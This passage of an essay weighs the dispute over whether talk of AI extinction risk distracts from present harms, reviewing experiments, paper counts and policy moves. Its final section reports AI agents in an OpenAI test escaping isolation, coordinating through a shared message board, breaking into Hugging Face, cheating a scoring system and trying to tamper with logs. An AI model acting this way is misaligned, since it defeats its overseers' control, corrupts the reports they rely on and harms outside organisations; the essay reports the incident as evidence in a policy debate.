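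This went much further towards Mitchell's position than the pause letter had. Unlike the pause, a licence for high-risk narrow AI could have covered the kind of software that misidentified Robert Williams. Only the two organisations signed the letter, so it doesn't show whether FLI had won over any of its critics.

On 22 October 2025, FLI returned to powerful future systems with its Statement on Superintelligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Unlike the pause letter, the statement sets no time limit and doesn't use GPT-4 as a benchmark.

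FLI counts 134,015 signatures on the statement, over four times as many as on the pause letter. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters as far apart as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Hinton and Bengio also signed. Hardin names only a tiny fraction of the signatories, and none of the Stochastic Parrots paper's four listed authors is among them. The four are also absent from FLI's selection of prominent signatories to the pause letter, which they had publicly opposed. The dangers Hardin lists begin with lost jobs and civil liberties and end with extinction. They do not include discrimination, which FLI had raised with Congress two years earlier.

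In March 2026, FLI announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, backed by conservative, progressive and civil society groups. The declaration argues that companies are using AI to replace people in more and more roles and to concentrate power in institutions that answer to nobody. The joint statement had also listed the concentration of power among the main dangers. However, FLI's summary of the declaration doesn't name any individual supporters, from Mitchell's side or any other.

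FLI also took on a more immediate harm that month. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. Three years earlier, FLI had mentioned in its FAQ the suicide of someone who had been talking to a chatbot.

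## What the evidence shows on the points in dispute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has worked on both extinction and more immediate harms since 2023, but one organisation's record can't show how talk of extinction affects what everyone else pays attention to. In 2023, both sides argued about that effect largely from impressions. Researchers have since studied it by running experiments and counting papers.

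### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics usually make the distraction argument in a sentence or two. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, spell out its premises in order to test them. Risto Uuk, the second author, works for FLI. In their version, discussion of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
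2. It helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
3. It helps AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

Another premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise.

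Swoboda and colleagues mostly deny that discussing catastrophic AI risks causes the effects critics attribute to it. Funding for generative AI grew to $25.2 billion, almost eight times its 2022 level, but they think ChatGPT explains both the funding and the concern about risk. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and tobacco and energy executives did so while playing down risks. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

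California is no longer an example of a state that rejected laws on advanced AI models. In September 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks. Silva and Oduro cite that law and a similar one in New York as evidence that political attention has shifted from present harms to catastrophic ones. The laws alone don't prove this, because a legislature can regulate advanced models without neglecting present harms such as those from hiring software.

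A bigger problem with the formal version is that Mitchell needs only the simpler claim that limited attention went to the wrong place. Swoboda and colleagues reply only briefly to that claim, saying that attention is not always zero-sum and pointing to signs that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, such as Google searches and continued funding for ethics organisations. They also concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might pay to remove prejudiced text from the training data, while one worried about extinction might think this does nothing to prevent it. So they deny that talk of extinction distracts people much, but accept that it may distract them a little.

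The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tried to measure the effect on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants (9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain). One group read five news headlines with short opening texts that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups.

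Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The table shows how much reading the catastrophic headlines changed the average rating compared with reading nothing.

| What people rated | Scale | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
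| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, both results in the first row and the +0.18 in the second remained significant. The only hint of distraction is the −0.42, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not reappear in the larger June experiment. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about catastrophe.

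This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, in which frightening headlines make people forget about bias. It can't settle the rest of the argument, because five headlines are not the same as years of news coverage, and participants can rate both dangers eight out of ten without having to choose between them. But a foundation can't award the same grant twice, a researcher who leaves a project on hiring software to work on rogue AI takes her expertise with her, and legislators have limited time for hearings. Money, expertise and laws could all shift towards extinction risk while the public stayed just as worried about discrimination.

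Conference papers give some idea of where researchers have spent their time. By Silva and Oduro's count, AI safety grew from 0.5% of papers at ten leading conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and because the conferences were growing, the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Safety research therefore did not shrink ethics research. It may have slowed the growth of ethics research, but paper counts can't establish whether it did.

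It is harder to judge whether fear of extinction has led governments to neglect present harms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assesses how ready 24 countries are to deal with risks from advanced AI. Most had set up institutions, but as a group they were weaker at technical safety testing, which AI safety researchers want, and at accountability, which Mitchell wants. Fewer than 30% had reliable arrangements for reporting AI incidents, which would help with both kinds of risk. If fear of extinction had drawn governments away from present harms, we would expect them to be much better at safety testing than they were.

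### Whose harms do researchers study?

Silva and Oduro examined which harms the growing field of AI safety covers. They had a language model sort 69,290 papers published between 2020 and 2025 by main subject, using their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,182 as safety papers and 4,226 as ethics papers. Of the safety papers, 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

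Yet few of the safety papers were about catastrophe either. Only 28 dealt mainly with the control of AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Nearly three-quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. That count of 28 is probably too low, since some interpretability research may be meant to catch models deceiving people. It also leaves out preprints and company reports. Still, papers about extinction do not appear to have taken over the big conferences.

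The gap between 11% and 78% partly reflects the coding rules. Silva and Oduro did not count a warning about catastrophe as a mention of harm to people, so an abstract about preventing AI from killing everyone could be coded as mentioning no harm. They also classified research on bias in language models as ethics unless its main concern was safety. They acknowledge that this partly creates the separation between research on race and safety research.

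The complete absence of Black communities from the safety papers is harder to explain away. Of the ethics papers, 1.8% named them, and at that rate about 40 safety papers would have done so. A few may discuss Black users in the body text, which the model did not read. The coding also has errors. When a second language model disagreed with the first, one of the researchers checked the abstracts and agreed with the first model in 96 of 131 cases. But errors at that rate would not explain a count of zero where about 40 were expected.

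Silva and Oduro's most telling example is the software that developers use to detect abusive language and train models to avoid it. Several papers found that these tools, which are meant to make AI safer, harm speakers of African American English. The researchers framed and published this work as ethics, so the people best placed to fix the tools may never read about the harm.

This division of labour also affects what companies do. AI developers publish frameworks that commit them to act if a model crosses certain thresholds, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon. According to Silva and Oduro, most of these frameworks set no threshold for discrimination, with NVIDIA's and Cohere's among the exceptions. A company whose framework lacks one could find that its model treats Black users worse and have no duty under that framework to act. This gap supports Mitchell's complaint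 better than the paper counts do.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. However, they classed 51% of the authors in this analysis as mixed because those authors' papers contained keywords from both fields. This is a lenient test, but the result is still difficult to reconcile with two completely separate camps.

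Another of Roytburg and Miller's results suggests a smaller divide. In a network that links researchers who have written a paper together, they could connect 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers within five steps. When they shuffled the labels at random, they could connect 21.5%. The two groups are further apart than chance would make them, but not by much.

The two fields are also less hostile to each other than the quarrel over the pause letter suggests. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to assess how 3,536 safety and ethics papers treat the other field. (Kasirzadeh also works at Google DeepMind.) They classed 95.4% as disengaged, meaning they ignore the other field or mention it only in passing. They found attempts to discredit the other side in only 32 papers, 26 of them from ethics, and serious attempts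 to work across the two fields in another 59.

The researchers checked some of the model's judgements by hand and at first agreed with them only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own answers, so the higher figure is not an independent check. The counts for small categories could easily be off by a few papers, but the overall finding of mutual neglect is much more reliable.

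Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers often work on the same problems. Both groups worry that benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to, that nobody can explain how a model reached its answer, and that governance is weak. Some techniques for explaining a model's answer are useful both to ethics researchers, who may want to help a rejected loan applicant appeal, and to safety researchers, who want to know whether the model is deceptive.

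This gives some support to Mitchell's 2024 claim that the solutions to present and existential harms are largely the same. The overlap is smaller in technical work. About a fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with making models robust against attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers did.

None of these studies tests whether fear of extinction is mainly a concern of privileged people. That would take polls that break down answers by race, sex and income. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for gender and political ideology, but they report averages for everyone together. Their results show that people in general worry more about immediate harms, but not whether a poor Black woman fears extinction less than a rich white man does. Counting conference papers doesn't help either, because what researchers publish is a poor guide to what the public fears.

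### The break-in at Hugging Face

In 2023, Mitchell and her co-authors could distinguish fairly clearly between the harms of systems in use and the imagined dangers of future ones. That became harder in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the company Mitchell had joined in 2021.

Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of AI agents, according to the opening of their report, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate through a shared message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and roughly 700 worked together towards goals that none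 could have reached alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

The agents also tried to cheat on the test. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* says that they developed a general method of cheating within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the results, and also tried to tamper with logs.

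Some commentators thought the public reaction was overblown. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argues that the agents were "not properly restricted" and followed a logical path to an outside server. Calling this cheating or hacking, Higgins argues, repeats the industry's story about how powerful its products are. This is close to the joint statement's view of who is responsible for what AI does, since OpenAI built these agents, set the test and failed to contain them.

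But "cheating" is a fair word for trying to fool a scoring system. Poor restrictions explain how the agents got out, but not why they acted as they did once out. A system that will break into another company whenever its developers leave a gap in its restrictions is dangerous, even if it has no mind.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth took the event seriously without treating the agents as people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had described "secret AI civilizations" rising and falling inside OpenAI. Seth called that account "dangerously misleading", but agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that developers needed much better tests and containment. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) quotes and endorses Seth's reply in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*.

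Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call such a system an "agentic tool", meaning that it can pursue goals and act with some independence while people remain responsible for its aims and limits. The term fits Mitchell's 2025 position on autonomous agents, since she worried about losing control of them but did not credit them with genuine agency.

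The break-in doesn't fit either of the categories from 2023. The agents were under test, so this was not a harm from a product in ordinary use, and the victim was a company, not someone like Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested. But the harm wasn't hypothetical, because the agents got past their developer's controls and affected a real outside organisation. This is a small example of the loss of control that the pause letter warned about. The World Internet Conference report notes that Anthropic disclosed three other incidents that month in which models reached outside systems during tests, although in those cases Anthropic had misconfigured the test environments.

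Anyone who called loss of control pure speculation in 2023 now has good reason to change their mind. The evidence for extinction risk is weaker. Agents that can break into a company are still far from able to overpower humanity, and according to the World Internet Conference report, the evidence for catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement.

Meanwhile, reports of more familiar harms have increased. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitors media reports of AI incidents and hazards. According to the World Internet Conference report, the OECD monitor recorded about 2,700 in 2024, 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average rose from about 225 in 2024 to at least 575 in 2026. The records include deepfake fraud, impersonation, false content and disputes over automated decisions.

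These figures are a rough measure of press attention. They do not show that AI did two and a half times as much harm, because software sorts the news stories automatically, its methods have changed, and a hazard is something that could have caused harm but may not have. More journalists may also be looking for such stories. Still, reports of present harms increased during the same years in which warnings about extinction became common, which counts against the distraction argument, at least as it applies to the media.

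The World Internet Conference report accepts that attention and resources are limited, but it sorts risks by how urgent they are and how bad the consequences could be, rather than by whether they are present or future. Frequent harms with limited reach, such as fraud, need a quick response and remedies for the victims. Slow changes, such as effects on employment, need long-term monitoring. Where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test a system before releasing it.

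This is more useful than asking which danger comes first, because a wrongful arrest and an AI agent that escapes its controls need different responses. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, which shows a difficulty with relying on tests before release.
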